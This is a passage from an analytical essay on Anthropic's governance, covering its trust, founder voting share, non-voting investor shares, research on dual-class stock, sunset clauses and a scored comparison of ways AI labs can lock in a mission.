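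By September 2026 the charter no longer contained any override that stockholders could use alone. Its procedure for converting Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. Loops inferred that the failsafe must be in the private trust agreement. The analysis of the earlier charter had already found that the trust would have strong protection against charter amendments once it elected three of five directors, but not necessarily against changes to the trust agreement.

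The listing would have changed how the failsafe works even if nobody had edited a word of it. Suppose that it still required 85% of general votes, apparently the figure in an earlier version. The founders' special share now carries 50.1% of those votes and all the Class A shares together carry 49.9%. The founders would therefore need this part of the Class A votes:

(85 − 50.1) / 49.9 = 69.9%

In practice, the seven co-founders would need somewhat fewer votes from other shareholders, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly a tenth of the company. Even if all the other shareholders agreed, they couldn't reach a simple majority without the founders, let alone 85%.

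This calculation probably doesn't describe the listed company. If the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz concludes, they don't need 70% of the public's votes. Stokel-Walker reports, however, that changing the whole structure would be very hard because it requires substantial agreement among several parties. The trust may therefore be secure as an institution even if some of its decisions are open to challenge.

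Either way, the failsafe no longer gives investors the protection that Fried and Reiter valued. Public shareholders can't remove the trustees on their own in a general vote while the founders' share exists. If the trustees become reckless and the founders support them, public shareholders may have no practical remedy except selling their shares.

Anthropic has also prepared in case the trust disappears. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T share, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit purpose. This is a weak substitute for the trust, because the new holder could fill most of the board with people who interpret that purpose as it suits them.

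### What the trust has done

The trust's main visible activity has been appointing directors. It filled its four board seats with Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent; Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Hastings became the lead independent director. Two of the trust's appointees, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the safety and risk committee, which holds the board's main responsibility for safety.

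None of the four is a specialist in AI safety, but Narasimhan has relevant experience. At Novartis he oversaw the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Anthropic. A drug company can't sell a promising product until it has tested it thoroughly and convinced a regulator, and a director used to that system may be more patient with safety tests than one from a software company.

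The trust was slow to fill vacancies. Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026 and Kreps left on May 22, so all four of the trust's directors served together for less than six weeks. Kreps's seat was still empty on October 7, four and a half months later. The trust itself had only three of its five trustees from Cuéllar's departure in August until Stubbs's appointment on October 21. During those months, when a full set of trustees and directors probably mattered most, Anthropic amended its charter and prepared the listing that would give founders and employees new powers.

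Good candidates may have been hard to find, because a director or trustee has to understand a complicated company, have no conflicts of interest and be willing to accept a lot of public scrutiny. Delay may also have been better than a hasty choice. But the trustees could have appointed a temporary director, and the months before a listing were a bad time to leave the chief executive with the deciding vote.

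There is much less evidence of the trust's influence on safety. It reportedly had a role in limiting the release of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. If so, it probably acted through advice, because it had no formal power to stop a release on its own. The evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know what managers wanted to do before the trustees spoke to them. The episode would show much more influence if the trustees persuaded a reluctant company to hold back a valuable product than if managers already planned to limit the release.

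Another limit became clear in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally. The company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had promised that certain safeguards would be in place before it trained more powerful models. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advanced faster than the safeguards. The essay also cites a critic who had heard from employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses at the mast.

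Nothing public shows whether the trustees supported or opposed this. Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so their directors lacked a majority and could not have blocked the change without other directors' help. But they could have objected publicly. Perhaps they agreed with the company that a pause by one lab would achieve little if its rivals continued. Even with the guardian in place, the company dropped a promise that many employees considered binding. If such a promise matters to a lab's mission, its founders should write a charter that bars management from weakening it without the guardian's consent.

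### The case for the trust

Anthropic's defence begins with externalities, which are costs or benefits to people who took no part in a transaction. For example, a factory's neighbours breathe its smoke but have no say in how it operates. The general public can't bargain with a company the way its customers, workers and suppliers usually can. Anthropic argues that ordinary corporate governance serves the public worse as externalities grow, and that AI may create larger ones than any earlier technology.

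On this argument, a charter clause is not enough because stockholders still choose the directors and often pay them in shares. The trust adds what Anthropic calls "a different kind of stockholder", which can dismiss directors for neglecting the public interest, just as ordinary stockholders can dismiss them for neglecting profit. Directors whose seats depend on the trust therefore have a personal reason to take the public purpose seriously.

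The trust's designers add that safety and commercial success support each other, because a lab needs money and customers to lead on safety. This is often true, but a mission lock matters only when the two conflict. The designers were also Anthropic's lawyers, and two of them are partners at Wilson Sonsini, the firm that later advised the company on its listing. Their account is the best description of how the trust was meant to work, but it is less reliable on whether the trust works that way.

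In its original announcement, Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend that other companies copy it. Anthropic is now the world's most valuable public benefit corporation and still uses the same basic design, although there is little public evidence of how the trust works in a serious conflict.

### Weak expertise and removable guardians

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its current trustees have experience in global health, national security, economics and physics. Christiano, one of the original five trustees, is a leading safety researcher, but now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. If Anthropic's safety team and its managers disagreed about whether a model could deceive its developers, the trustees might struggle to tell who was right.

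In the trustees' defence, their job is to choose directors and judge whether the company's leaders are behaving responsibly, not to approve models. That takes experience of institutions and the confidence to resist powerful people. According to Anthropic, Shah praised Bernanke for the independence and judgment he had shown in running the Federal Reserve. Stubbs has led large scientific projects and uses AI in research. These are good qualifications for handling a crisis, but someone has to recognise the crisis first. A safety researcher would be a good choice for the vacant fifth seat, and adding another to the board's safety and risk committee would help even more.

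Critics disagree about whether the trustees are too easy or too hard to overrule. Jesse Fried, who told Fortune that the independent board at Ben & Jerry's was "an ill-considered arrangement", sees a way to overrule the trustees as a basic safeguard. People who worry more about AI think it weakens the protection of Anthropic's mission.

Much depends on who can overrule the trustees. Outside investors would probably use that power to protect profit. The founders say they share the trust's mission, so they may use it more carefully, but they also run the company the trust is supposed to oversee. A fast independent arbitrator, which might have helped at Ben & Jerry's, would avoid both problems and still let the trustees act at once to stop something dangerous.

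### Which documents are public

Secrecy makes all these questions harder to settle. On October 22, 2026, four days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. It also said the trust could block important company decisions. Anthropic and its lawyers mention only that the trust receives notice of such decisions. They may have left out a veto, or the report may have meant that the trust can block decisions through its directors.

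The listing made much more information available. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 and had amended it three times by November 17. The prospectus includes a chapter on the governance structure and its goals, a description of each class of stock, and a list of the risks the structure poses to investors. Companies that go public in the United States must also file their charter and bylaws, so outsiders no longer have to request Anthropic's charter from Delaware.

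The trust agreement and a voting agreement matter as much as the charter. The trust agreement governs how the trustees choose their successors and probably contains the failsafe. The trust appears to have signed the voting agreement with Anthropic's stockholders. Neither was public on October 7, when loops called on Anthropic to publish both and suggested that the listing might lead it to do so. A trust has no general duty to file its documents, and a summary in a prospectus can't fully replace them. For example, if the voting agreement required the trustees to appoint only people the founders had approved, the trust would still elect four of the seven directors, but the founders could block anyone likely to oppose them.

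## Founder voting control and non-voting investor shares

Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the board, but the company's seven founders decide nearly every other stockholder vote. Many founders of technology companies with no public mission have similar power because they sell investors most of the claim on profit but keep most of the votes.

### How founders sell shares and keep votes

A company can sell outsiders non-voting shares, give its founders shares with extra votes, or do both. Non-voting shares are simpler. If founders have 60% of the votes and the company sells $10 billion of non-voting shares, they still have 60%, though their claim on profits shrinks.

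High-vote shares usually carry a fixed number of votes, often ten, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's do. Each new one-vote share the company sells to the public lowers the founders' percentage of the votes. Founders also lose votes when they sell or donate high-vote shares, because these normally become one-vote shares when they change hands.

Anthropic gave its founders a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many other shares exist. If the Class A shares carry 10 billion votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. If the company then sells Class A shares carrying another 5 billion votes, the Class F share's total rises to about 15.06 billion.

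Voting control matters to Anthropic's founders because they own little of the company. According to Lichtenberg, each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund. These figures imply roughly 16.9 billion shares in total, so each founder owns about 1.4% and all seven together own about 9.9%. Before the filing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* had reported that Dario Amodei owned about 2%, among the smallest stakes in decades for a founder who takes a company public as its chief executive.

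The table compares the founders' votes under three systems, assuming that all other shares carry one vote:

| Founders' combined stake | One vote per share | Ten votes per share | Class F share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9%, at the listing | 9.9% | 52% | At least 50.1% |
| 7.9%, if new shares later make up a fifth of the company | 7.9% | 46% | At least 50.1% |
| 2.0%, if they instead give away 80% of their shares | 2.0% | 17% | At least 50.1% |

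Ten-vote shares would have given the founders a narrow majority at the listing, but one large share sale could have ended it.

### The rules of the Class F share

The Class F share belongs to a company called the Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, who has been at Anthropic since it began and is widely known as a co-founder, is not a member and has no say over the share.

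Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven members can control the share, because a majority directs it. Those four would own less than 6% of the company. Their votes decide general stockholder resolutions and elect the three directors the trust does not choose. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of these three seats, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The board could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but he would normally remain a director as long as most of the founders supported him.

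If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder leaves and the other six split three to three over a merger. If 55% of the Class A votes favour the merger, 55% of the Class F votes do too, and it passes. Public shareholders can decide a vote this way only when the founders have no majority, and even then the founders' own Class A shares count.

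The Class F share has no expiry date, but it ends once the number of founders in the LLC, originally seven, has stayed below three for 90 days. With only three left, two people could direct the share, and if both had given away 80% of their present shares, they would together own less than 0.6% of Anthropic. According to Dina, the founders can also name successors in confidential, ranked lists, so outsiders may not know who would next have a say over the share.

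KSL reports that when the share ends, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. On a board of seven, a hostile buyer could then replace at most three directors at one annual meeting and would need another year to gain a majority. The trust's power to choose most of the directors would be a much larger obstacle, so the staggered terms matter mainly if the trust loses that power.

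The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares the plan to the voting arrangement at Palantir, a data-analysis company. Palantir's three founders can together cast just under half of all votes, even after selling much of their stock, as long as they jointly keep a minimum number of shares. Anthropic's founders can give away more, and Lichtenberg writes that a founder could part with 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

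### Non-voting shares for partners, and giving equity away

Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares mostly belong to strategic partners, including Amazon and Google. Both companies supply Anthropic with computing power and also compete with it, so they might use votes to serve their own businesses. Having no votes can also help the partners with competition regulators. Britain's competition authority examined Google's partnership with Anthropic in 2024 and decided that it did not give Google material influence over the company, which would have been harder to argue if Google had held a large voting stake.

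A partner that wants to leave shouldn't have to accept a lower price, because its Class N shares generally become Class A shares when it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. With the Class F share, these conversions reduce only the influence of other Class A holders, whereas they would gradually erode the founders' majority if the founders held ten-vote shares instead.

Anthropic also used Class N shares for its Public Benefit Fund, which it owns through a separate company. The board can add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the initial 5% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Because the fund holds Class N shares, it can grow without affecting who controls Anthropic.

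Each Anthropic founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, 80% of one founder's stake was worth about $17 billion. In 2016, after Mark Zuckerberg had pledged to give away 99% of his Facebook shares, most of which carry ten votes each, Facebook planned to issue non-voting shares that he could give away while keeping his high-vote ones. Investors sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before he was due to testify. Anthropic asked its shareholders for approval before it listed, when it had no public shareholders to object.

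The pledge probably makes the founders better guardians of the mission. Suppose a founder who owns 1.4% of the imaginary lab is deciding whether to release the dangerous model, which would earn $5 billion a year. The founder's share of those earnings would be about $70 million a year, but only $14 million after giving away 80% of the stake. Investors have reason to dislike the pledge, because founders who own less of a company lose less when they harm it.

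### Founder control at other AI companies

Anthropic spreads control among seven people, while its competitors mostly give it to one:

| Company | Who has control | Known terms | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, alongside the trust | One share with 50.1% of general votes | Prospectus |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Ten-vote shares that give him about 60% of the votes with about 13% of the equity | Securities filings |
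| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | High-vote shares; before the merger with xAI, he reportedly had about 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity | Share class documented, earlier percentages reported |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | A board vote that outweighs those of all the other directors, and authority to vote the founding team's high-vote shares | Press reports from 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Probably Ilya Sutskever | Terms do not appear to be public | Inference from his role as founder and chief executive |

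Meta's high-vote founder shares are the best-documented arrangement, because the company has reported them to shareholders every year since its listing. Mira Murati's reported terms at Thinking Machines are more unusual. They give her a weighted board vote, which lets her overrule the directors without first replacing them, as a founder with only high-vote shares would have to do. Several of the company's co-founders have since left, so the terms may have changed.

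Weinberg and Pau called Anthropic's trust "a more unconventional buffer against outside shareholder influence" than high-vote shares, which are now common among technology founders. No other company in the table is known to have an independent guardian, so the founders of those companies can probably change the mission without asking anyone outside the company. Anthropic's founders need the approval of a majority of the board to amend the charter, and the trust chooses a majority of the directors.

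### What investors pay for weak votes

The most direct evidence comes from studies of dual-class companies, which have at least two classes of stock with different voting rights. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compiled a list of such companies in the United States from 1995 to 2002. They made up about 6% of listed companies, and their insiders had on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the claim on profit.

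The study found that companies were worth more relative to their assets when insiders had a larger claim on profit, and less when insiders had more votes. This pattern could be misleading if founders keep extra votes mainly at companies that would be worth less anyway. The study therefore repeated the analysis using facts that predict a dual-class structure but should not affect today's value, such as whether the company was named after a person when it listed. The estimates were similar but less certain.

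By this logic, investors should be wary of Anthropic, whose founders have more than half of the votes but about a tenth of the equity. The gap will widen if the founders honour their pledges. But few companies in the study had a gap that large, and none had a trust like Anthropic's, so the results can't show how large a discount to expect.

Masulis, Wang and Xie's *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009) found that as the gap between insiders' votes and their claim on profit widened, investors valued each dollar of the company's cash less, chief executives earned more, and managers more often made acquisitions that lowered the share price. The finding about cash is especially relevant to a frontier lab like Anthropic, which keeps a very large cash reserve that public shareholders can't stop the founders and directors from spending badly.

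The valuation discount on dual-class companies seems to depend on a company's age. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste followed several hundred American dual-class companies over more than three decades and matched them with similar single-class companies. At listing, the dual-class companies were worth more on average. This premium disappeared over roughly the next six to nine years and tended to become a discount, while the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity grew.

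The early premium may exist because a founder's vision is most valuable while the company is young. It may instead reflect the quality of the business, if only founders with unusually attractive companies can keep extra votes. In that case, the companies might have been worth even more with ordinary shares.

The earlier *What's in a Vote?* (Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, 2008) instead found that dual-class companies that listed in the 1990s had lower prices relative to their fundamentals than single-class companies, both at listing and for at least the next five years. The two studies used different companies and methods of comparison, so the premium at listing is less certain than the finding that dual-class structures become more costly with age.

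Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with dual-class stock outperformed similar shares by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class underperformed them by 2.4 points. Early shareholders in the dual-class companies did well, but the figures don't establish that those companies raised money cheaply. If investors had demanded a low listing price because of their weak votes, their later returns would have been higher.

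Alphabet, which owns Google, has public shares with one vote and others with none, and the two have usually traded within a few percent of each other. Its founders control a majority of the votes, so an outsider who buys the voting shares still can't outvote them. The small price difference suggests that public shareholders place little value on a minority vote, but it doesn't measure what the company would be worth if the founders gave up control.

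Founder control can also reduce the number of investors who buy a company's stock. In 2017, S&P Dow Jones Indices barred newly listed companies with more than one class of stock from the S&P 500, which kept index funds that track it from buying them. It lifted the ban in 2023. Large investors still object to unequal votes, yet 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

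Founder control therefore probably costs a sought-after lab little at the listing. A discount that appears seven years later matters only if the company is still selling shares, and a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars of computing contracts may need to.

### The case for sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends founders' extra votes on a set date or after a set event. A company might convert its founders' ten-vote shares into ordinary ones after seven years, when the founders' stake falls below 5%, or when they die or stop working there. Anthropic's rule is a sunset tied to membership of the LLC.

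*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) makes the main case for having founder control expire on a fixed date unless shareholders unaffiliated with the founder vote to extend it. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that a founder's special skill may fade as markets and technology change, while the harm from unchecked control grows as the founder's stake shrinks. Founders will rarely give up control, even when doing so would raise the company's value, because they bear only a small part of the loss from keeping it and enjoy all of the power. Their example is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties while people close to him fought in court over his mental capacity.

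Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, presented supporting evidence in a 2018 speech. He examined 157 dual-class companies that had listed over the previous 15 years, nearly half of which had a sunset clause. Companies with and without the clause had similar valuations in the first two years after listing, but after seven or more years, those without it traded at a significant discount to those with it. The clause may not explain the whole difference, because founders who accept one may also be more careful with investors' money in other ways.

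Supporters of permanent control reply that a fixed end date may arrive at a bad time. A buyer could wait for it, and managers might spend the preceding year raising the share price to win a vote on an extension. The problem is worse for a mission-driven lab, because the vote would give investors the decision that the structure was meant to keep from them.

A lab can avoid this by deciding who receives the founders' power when it ends. A sunset limits the founders without weakening the mission if their votes pass to a mission guardian, or if a guardian rather than the public shareholders decides whether to extend them. Anthropic's rule does part of this. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders leave, although the trust would still lack the founders' majority in general votes. But the rule depends only on how many founders remain, so it would not remove founders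 who stayed for thirty years after losing their judgment or their interest in safety.

### Does founder control protect a mission?

Founder voting control does protect against pressure from investors. A simple majority of votes can remove a public benefit corporation's mission clause, so founders who hold that majority can block the change. They can also refuse a takeover and survive a campaign like the one that ousted Etsy's chief executive. A founder who wants to spend heavily on safety can keep doing so through several bad quarters.

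Voting control also protects a founder who wants to abandon the mission. A chief executive who is also the lab's controlling founder can more easily release a dangerous model. Shareholders who fear lawsuits or a public disaster can't stop the release, and the founder can vote out directors who resist. xAI dropped its public benefit status in 2024 while its founder, Elon Musk, was in charge.

Meta's shareholders tried for years to make the company take children's safety more seriously, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat their proposals. The sponsors of one 2024 proposal estimated that it won more than half of the votes that management didn't control. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Jerusalem Post. Some investors in this case wanted more protection for the public than the founder did, although investors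 are often the greatest threat to a company's mission.

The sale of Dow Jones, publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, shows how much depends on the people who hold the votes. The Bancroft family had controlled the company for about a century, and by 2007 held roughly 64% of the votes with a quarter of the equity. That year Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation offered about 65% more than the market price. Much of the family feared for the newspaper's independence and at first opposed the sale, but within three months enough of them had changed their minds for it to go ahead.

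The Ochs-Sulzberger family's high-vote shares in the New York Times Company elect about 70% of its directors. The family kept them through the financial crisis, when the company suspended its dividend for more than four years. Differences in wealth and unity between the two families probably mattered, but so did the legal arrangements. High-vote shares let both families refuse a buyer. The Sulzbergers had also made it harder for themselves to accept one by putting their votes in a family trust, whose stated aim is to keep the newspaper independent and whose trustees face strict limits on selling.

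Anthropic's seven founders have no comparable public duty when they vote the Class F share. Anthropic justifies their power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have some claim to this, since they left OpenAI together, stayed united for more than five years and have promised to give most of their wealth away. Four of the seven must agree, which makes it harder for one person's ambition or bad judgment to decide the company's future. But the seven have known each other for years, two are siblings, and they have grown rich from the same company, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

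The founders' idea of the mission also allows a great deal of risk. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that AI that improves itself is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Someone who considers that plan reckless would see the Class F share as protecting it from correction. The founders may believe that the plan serves humanity, but their votes ensure only that their view prevails over investors'.

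Succession weakens the case further. Investors can study the seven founders' records, but not those of successors whose names are confidential. Anthropic could bind its founders' votes more firmly to the company's public purpose by putting the Class F share in a trust, as the Sulzbergers did with their shares. The trust would have a written duty to vote for that purpose, and an outsider would be able to enforce it.

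## Ranking the options on both measures

The table below compares seven options, the last of which is OpenAI's arrangement before October 2025. A supermajority of investors can end a removable trust, as in Anthropic's original design, but cannot end a trust without a failsafe.

Each option has a score from 0 to 3 on six tests of binding strength and four parts of capital cost. A higher score means stronger binding or a higher capital cost. The letters show the quality of the evidence: A for law, published terms or research on many companies, B for one or two cases, and C for mostly inference. The scores are for each option used alone, although a lab should add a charter clause to whichever other option it chooses.

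| | Charter clause alone | Founder votes | Veto share | Removable trust | Trust without a failsafe | Foundation with a voting majority | Nonprofit control with a profit cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions covered | 3A, every board decision | 3A, every shareholder vote | 1A, sale and purpose | 2A, all, but through directors | 2A, all, but through directors | 2A, all, but through directors | 3A, the whole business |
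| Power given | 1A, a duty | 3A, choice of directors | 2A, a veto | 3A, choice of most directors | 3A, choice of most directors | 3A, choice of directors | 3A, direct management |
| Difficulty of undoing it | 0A, majority vote | 0B, founders' own choice | 3B, guardian has to refuse | 1A, investor supermajority | 2C, trustees' consent | 3A, irrevocable gift | 2B, states can object |
| Enforcement | 1A, courts defer to boards | 0A, no duty to the mission | 2C, breaches easy to spot | 1A, only company and investors | 1C, only company and investors | 2A, state supervision | 2B, attorneys general |
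| Guardians' independence | 0A, no guardian | 0A, founders own shares | 2B, no stake, little discretion | 1C, no stake, but fear of removal | 2C, no stake or fear of removal | 1A, stake in profits | 2B, small stake, two managers on board |
| Survival of a walkout | 0B, investors choose the board | 2C, staff loyal to founders | 1C, few clashes with staff | 1C, untested | 1C, untested | 1C, untested at a lab | 0B, failed in 2023 |
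| **Binding strength (of 18)** | 5 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Lower price | 0A, no clear discount | 1A, discount grows with age | 1C, no takeover premium | 1C, some risk of override | 2C, no protection from override | 1A, no large discount found | 3B, cap on the best outcomes |
| Harsher terms | 0C, ordinary terms | 0C, founders in demand | 0C, little to bargain over | 1B, extra seat for investors | 1C, similar demands | 1C, minority protections | 3B, money tied to restructuring |
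| Lost investors | 0A, ordinary funds invest | 1A, some institutions object | 1B, few at Ziel | 0B, plenty at Anthropic | 0B, plenty at Anthropic's listing | 2A, refusal of low-vote shares | 2C, fewer with capped returns |
| Delay | 0A, simple at founding | 0A, common at listings | 0C, one charter provision | 1C, questions at listing | 1C, questions at listing | 1C, tax and legal work | 3B, 18 months of talks |
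| **Capital cost (of 12)** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 11 |

The foundation and nonprofit control with a cap tie for first on binding strength, just ahead of the veto share and the trust without a failsafe. The removable trust comes next, then founder votes, and the charter clause is last. The charter clause is the cheapest option. Founder votes and the veto share cost slightly more, followed by the removable trust, the trust without a failsafe and the foundation. Nonprofit control costs more than twice as much as any other option.

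That last gap is probably real, but a gap of one point means very little. Of the 70 scores, 23 are mostly inference. Seven of those are for the trust without a failsafe, and no lab is known to have had that exact structure. The foundation's scores are based mainly on evidence from Denmark, and American tax law would make its structure harder to copy.

The totals also weight all six tests equally. A lab that worries mainly about dangerous releases might count the first two tests twice, because a guardian with no say over releases can't stop one. The nonprofit would then lead with 18 points out of 24, followed by the foundation with 17 and the trust without a failsafe with 16. The veto share would drop in the ranking, tying with founder votes and the removable trust at 14, and the clause would have 9.

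### Which options are dominated

One option dominates another if it binds at least as firmly and its capital cost is no higher. On the unweighted totals, the foundation dominates nonprofit control with a cap, because both score 12 on binding strength and the foundation costs less than half as much. This result depends on the weighting, since the nonprofit scores higher on binding strength when the first two tests count twice.

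The case against the cap is much stronger. A cap gives nobody power over a release and makes the structure no harder to undo, yet it accounts for most of the cost. It removes investors' reason to want more profit only once they reach it, and until then they have a strong reason to demand its removal, as OpenAI's investors did. Nonprofit control therefore binds about as firmly without a cap, and costs far less. A lab that wants to share extreme profits with the public could instead give its nonprofit ordinary shares.

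The veto share ranks above founder votes because it scores 11 points to their 8 at the same cost. Its lead disappears if the first two tests are given double weight, but founder votes have a more basic weakness, which is that they protect a mission only as long as the founders believe in it.

The veto share also dominates both kinds of trust on the same totals. This result is misleading, because high scores for independence and permanence can't make up for having no say over a release. A lab worried about a sale might reasonably choose the veto share over a trust, but the veto share is not a substitute for a trust at the imaginary lab with a dangerous model.

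The two trusts are the closest comparison. The trust without a failsafe scores at least as high as the removable trust on all six tests, so on these measures only a lower cost of capital could justify the removable trust. The removable trust scores one point better on cost of capital in the table, because investors should pay more if they can remove a reckless guardian.

Anthropic's listing raises doubts about whether letting shareholders remove trustees helps a lab raise money. Its public shareholders can't remove the trustees on their own, yet the offering raised a record sum, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If a trust whose shareholders lack that power could raise just as much, it would match or beat the removable trust on both measures. But demand for the shares was exceptional, and investors may have counted on the founders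 and employees to overrule a reckless trustee.

Fried and Reiter would rank the removable trust much higher, because they also count the damage that guardians can do to the mission. Binding strength doesn't measure whether guardians use their power well. A lab that distrusts its choice of guardians may want a way to remove them even if that doesn't help it raise capital.

### How the order changes with the threat

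A lab should also consider which threat is most likely, because no option is best against all of them:

| Threat | Strongest options | Weakest options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile buyer | Veto share, foundation, nonprofit control | Charter clause |
| Profit-seeking board | Nonprofit control, foundation, trust without a failsafe | Charter clause, veto share |
| Founder who changes course | Nonprofit control, foundation, trust without a failsafe | Founder votes |
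| Captured guardians | Veto share with fixed instructions | Foundation, both kinds of trust |
| Staff revolt | Founder votes | Nonprofit control |

Hostile buyers are central to the theory of amoral drift, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed in 2017. They argued that public companies gradually drop their social commitments, partly because boards fear takeovers and partly because directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains why even shareholders who care about the public may sell to a buyer who doesn't.

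Suppose a shareholder would gain $10,000 by accepting an offer for the imaginary lab, and would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm the buyer would do. If the decision were this shareholder's alone, the shareholder would refuse. But if the chance that one small holding decides the outcome is 1 in 1,000, refusing prevents only $50 worth of harm on average:

$50,000 × 1/1,000 = $50

When thousands of shareholders each assume that others will determine the result, they sell, and the company goes to a buyer most of them would have rejected if the choice had been theirs alone. A veto share solves this problem because one holder makes the whole decision. Founders and foundations with a majority also decide alone, although founders may still want the money.

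Much of this order reverses if the board is profit-seeking. A trust, foundation or nonprofit can replace the directors, and so can founders with a majority if they still support the mission, but the holder of a veto share can't.

If a founder changes course, founder voting control protects the mission less well than a charter clause alone. With only a clause, the other shareholders might replace the founder, which Meta's shareholders could not do. They might do so to protect their money, but replacing the founder would also help the mission if the new plan was reckless as well as unprofitable.

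A removable trust is a far more reliable check on guardians who do too much than on those who do too little. Investors can dismiss guardians who have become too close to management, but they have no financial reason to, because a trustee who approves every profitable release costs them nothing. They are more likely to remove a stubborn trustee or one who pursues a private cause, like the Ben & Jerry's directors.

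Veto shares resist capture because their holders have few choices to make. If the charter requires a foundation to refuse every sale, managers gain little by befriending its directors. This protection disappears if the foundation has discretion to approve a sale that serves the mission.

Founder voting control probably survives a staff revolt best, since employees who join a lab because of its founders are less likely to leave over the founders' decisions. The evidence is thin, because OpenAI's staff followed a chief executive who did not have a majority of the votes. A revolt can also help the mission, for example if staff threaten to resign over a dangerous release. Founders with secure votes could ignore that threat more easily than a board that needed the staff's support could.

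### Employees and suppliers with shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* would give the walkout test far more weight than the table does. It argues that AI labs have protected themselves against shareholders when the bigger threat comes from employees and technology suppliers who own shares. It calls them superstakeholders. The argument runs as follows:

1. Founders distrust investors who want profit, so they move power from shareholders to a protected board.
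2. A young lab can't afford to pay scarce researchers and computing suppliers entirely in cash, so it also gives them shares.
3. Shares change what these people want. An employee on a salary prefers a stable company, but one with shares gains more from a risky success.
4. Unlike ordinary shareholders, employees and suppliers can cripple the lab by withdrawing their labour or computing power.
5. The protected board has no defence against them, and the company drifts towards profit anyway.

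OpenAI's crisis fits this account. In February 2024, employees completed a share sale that valued the company at $80 billion, nearly triple the $29 billion valuation in the previous year's sale. Some outside investors had considered writing their stakes down to zero after the board dismissed Altman. Altman had said a few months earlier that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

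By the walkout test alone, founder votes rank first, and nonprofit control ties for last with the charter clause. The differences between the other options hardly matter by this test, because none of them controls the people who can leave.

The chapter goes too far in calling the threat from traditional shareholders "virtually nonexistent". Soon after it was published, SoftBank used its funding to press OpenAI to restructure, and Anthropic now has public shareholders. OpenAI's safety committee has also delayed models without any known staff revolt, so staff don't resist every use of a guardian's power.

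Anthropic's listing has given employees formal votes, and its latest private sale brought in more technology companies as shareholders. These companies have almost no votes, but get their power from supplying chips and computing. Still, a lab's staff don't all want the same thing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes true believers, people hoping to profit from the listing, and effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible. Such divisions could protect guardians, who are much safer if half the staff threaten to leave than if 90% do.

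The chapter considers two ways of giving superstakeholders better incentives. The first is to tie the number of shares employees receive to safety results over several years, which an independent body like Anthropic's trust could judge. But many share awards pay out after three years, and a researcher's work might cause harm much later. Few people would accept a job that made them wait decades for their pay.

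The second is low-interest debt that converts into shares if the lab abandons its mission. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion, including its debt, borrows $10 billion at 2% interest instead of 8%, which saves it $600 million a year. If the debt converts, the lenders receive 20% of the company instead of repayment, and the other shareholders' stake falls from $90 billion to $80 billion.

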